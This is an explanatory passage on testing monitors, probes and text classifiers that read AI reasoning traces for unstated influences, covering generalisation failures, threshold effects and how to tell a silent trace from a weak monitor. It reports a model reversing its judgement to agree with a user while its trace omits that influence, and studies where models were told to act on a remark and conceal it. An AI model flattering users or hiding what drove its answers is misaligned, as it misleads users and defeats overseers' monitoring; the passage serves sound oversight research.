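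In the test of a user's opinion, Qwen3-32B judged whether people in online anecdotes had behaved badly. In one example, it judged that a man had not behaved badly by objecting to his wife meeting single men alone. When the user suggested that he had, the model reversed its judgement. Its trace covered the man's friends and his marriage but did not mention the user's opinion.

Ivanova and colleagues used g-mean² to score the methods on familiar anecdotes and on a different task, judging whether online comments were sarcastic. A monitor given a few labelled examples scored 0.825 on the anecdotes, slightly above the best probe. On the sarcasm task, both monitors and probes fell to about chance. The word-frequency classifier's score dropped the least, so the text still contained some signs of the user's influence.

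Part of the fall came from the thresholds the methods used to separate suspicious traces from harmless ones. The team had chosen each threshold on the anecdotes, and it was often wrong for the sarcasm task. Scores fell less on a measure that doesn't depend on the threshold, so a developer with labelled examples of the new task could recover some of the lost performance by adjusting the threshold.

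With the professor's suggestion, monitors scored 0.77 on familiar questions. On new questions about everyday physical problems, a monitor without examples fell to 0.46, while the best probe scored 0.67. The professor in this test is always right. In an earlier version, where the suggestion could be wrong, a monitor could reach an AUROC above 0.96, apparently by checking whether the model's answer was correct. A reference answer provides the same shortcut, but a capable monitor can work out the answer without one.

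Uncertainty is another possible shortcut. In the test involving a user's opinion, a measure of how undecided the model was during its reasoning had an AUROC of 0.83, even though it included no information about the opinion's role. This makes it more likely that Mirtaheri and Belkin's probes also relied partly on uncertainty.

No single method did best on every task, but a combination chosen using familiar material beat the human reviewers on six of the seven main tasks. This is a reason to combine methods, although probes and word classifiers need many labelled examples of the behaviour they are meant to detect, while a monitor can start from a description of it.

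### Telling a silent text from a weak reader

Low scores on these tasks, like those on Flaky Tools, could mean either that the text lacks the evidence or that the monitor misses it. In the task of predicting when a model will stop reasoning, GPT-5.2 predicted that the model was about to stop in at least 93% of cases on unfamiliar material, although the true figure was half. The classifier based on word frequencies did much better using only the text, so the text contained useful evidence that GPT-5.2 missed.

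Duzan and Stickland provide the best evidence that the text itself limits detection, because their monitor was told which remark to look for. They gave the model each remark either in passing or with an instruction to act on it and conceal doing so. With the instruction, the monitor detected 60% to 94% of changed answers, depending on the task. Without it, detection was 41 to 46 percentage points lower on two of the four tasks, 11 points lower on another and about the same on the last.

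Since the monitor was the same, most of the difference must come from the traces. A model that has been told to hide something often mentions the instruction, but a passing remark can affect its choice without leaving such an obvious sign. When Duzan and Stickland added a system prompt meant to keep irrelevant details out of everyday choices, detection fell from 16% to 5%, even though the details still influenced the choices.

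Testers could separate the two limits by giving a monitor the same traces twice, first with a general request to find problems and then with a request that names the planted consideration. In the prescription test, the second request would ask whether the trace considers if drug A is safe with the patient's other medicine. Suppose the monitor catches 40 of 200 silent cases with the general request and 180 with the specific one. In the 140 additional cases, it could recognise the omission, but only when the request named the interaction. A checklist like the one Fox and colleagues used for clinical notes could fix that weakness if it included the interaction.

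Naming the interaction also reveals to the monitor that drug A is dangerous, which could lead it to flag every prescription for drug A. Testers should therefore include traces from the same patient files that consider the interaction and still recommend drug A. A monitor that is reading the trace will report the interaction as missing only from the traces that leave it out. If the monitor reports it missing from both kinds of trace, it has judged the prescription instead of the reasoning.

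When a trace skips a consideration, any reader told which one to look for can see that it is missing, so a monitor that still overlooks it has misread the trace. Unstated influences are harder to detect, because an influence's absence from the trace doesn't show that it affected the answer. If telling the monitor which influence to look for doesn't help, testers can try a stronger monitor and then a text classifier trained on labelled traces. If either succeeds, the text contained usable evidence. If both fail but a probe trained on the model's activations with the same labels succeeds on new kinds of cases, the evidence is probably in the activations and not in the text.

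If every method failed, that would not show whether there was anything to detect. Ivanova and colleagues face this problem in detecting unusual answers, where most methods performed near chance on new questions. The traces and activations may contain no sign that an answer is unusual, or the sign may be too subtle for the methods they tried.
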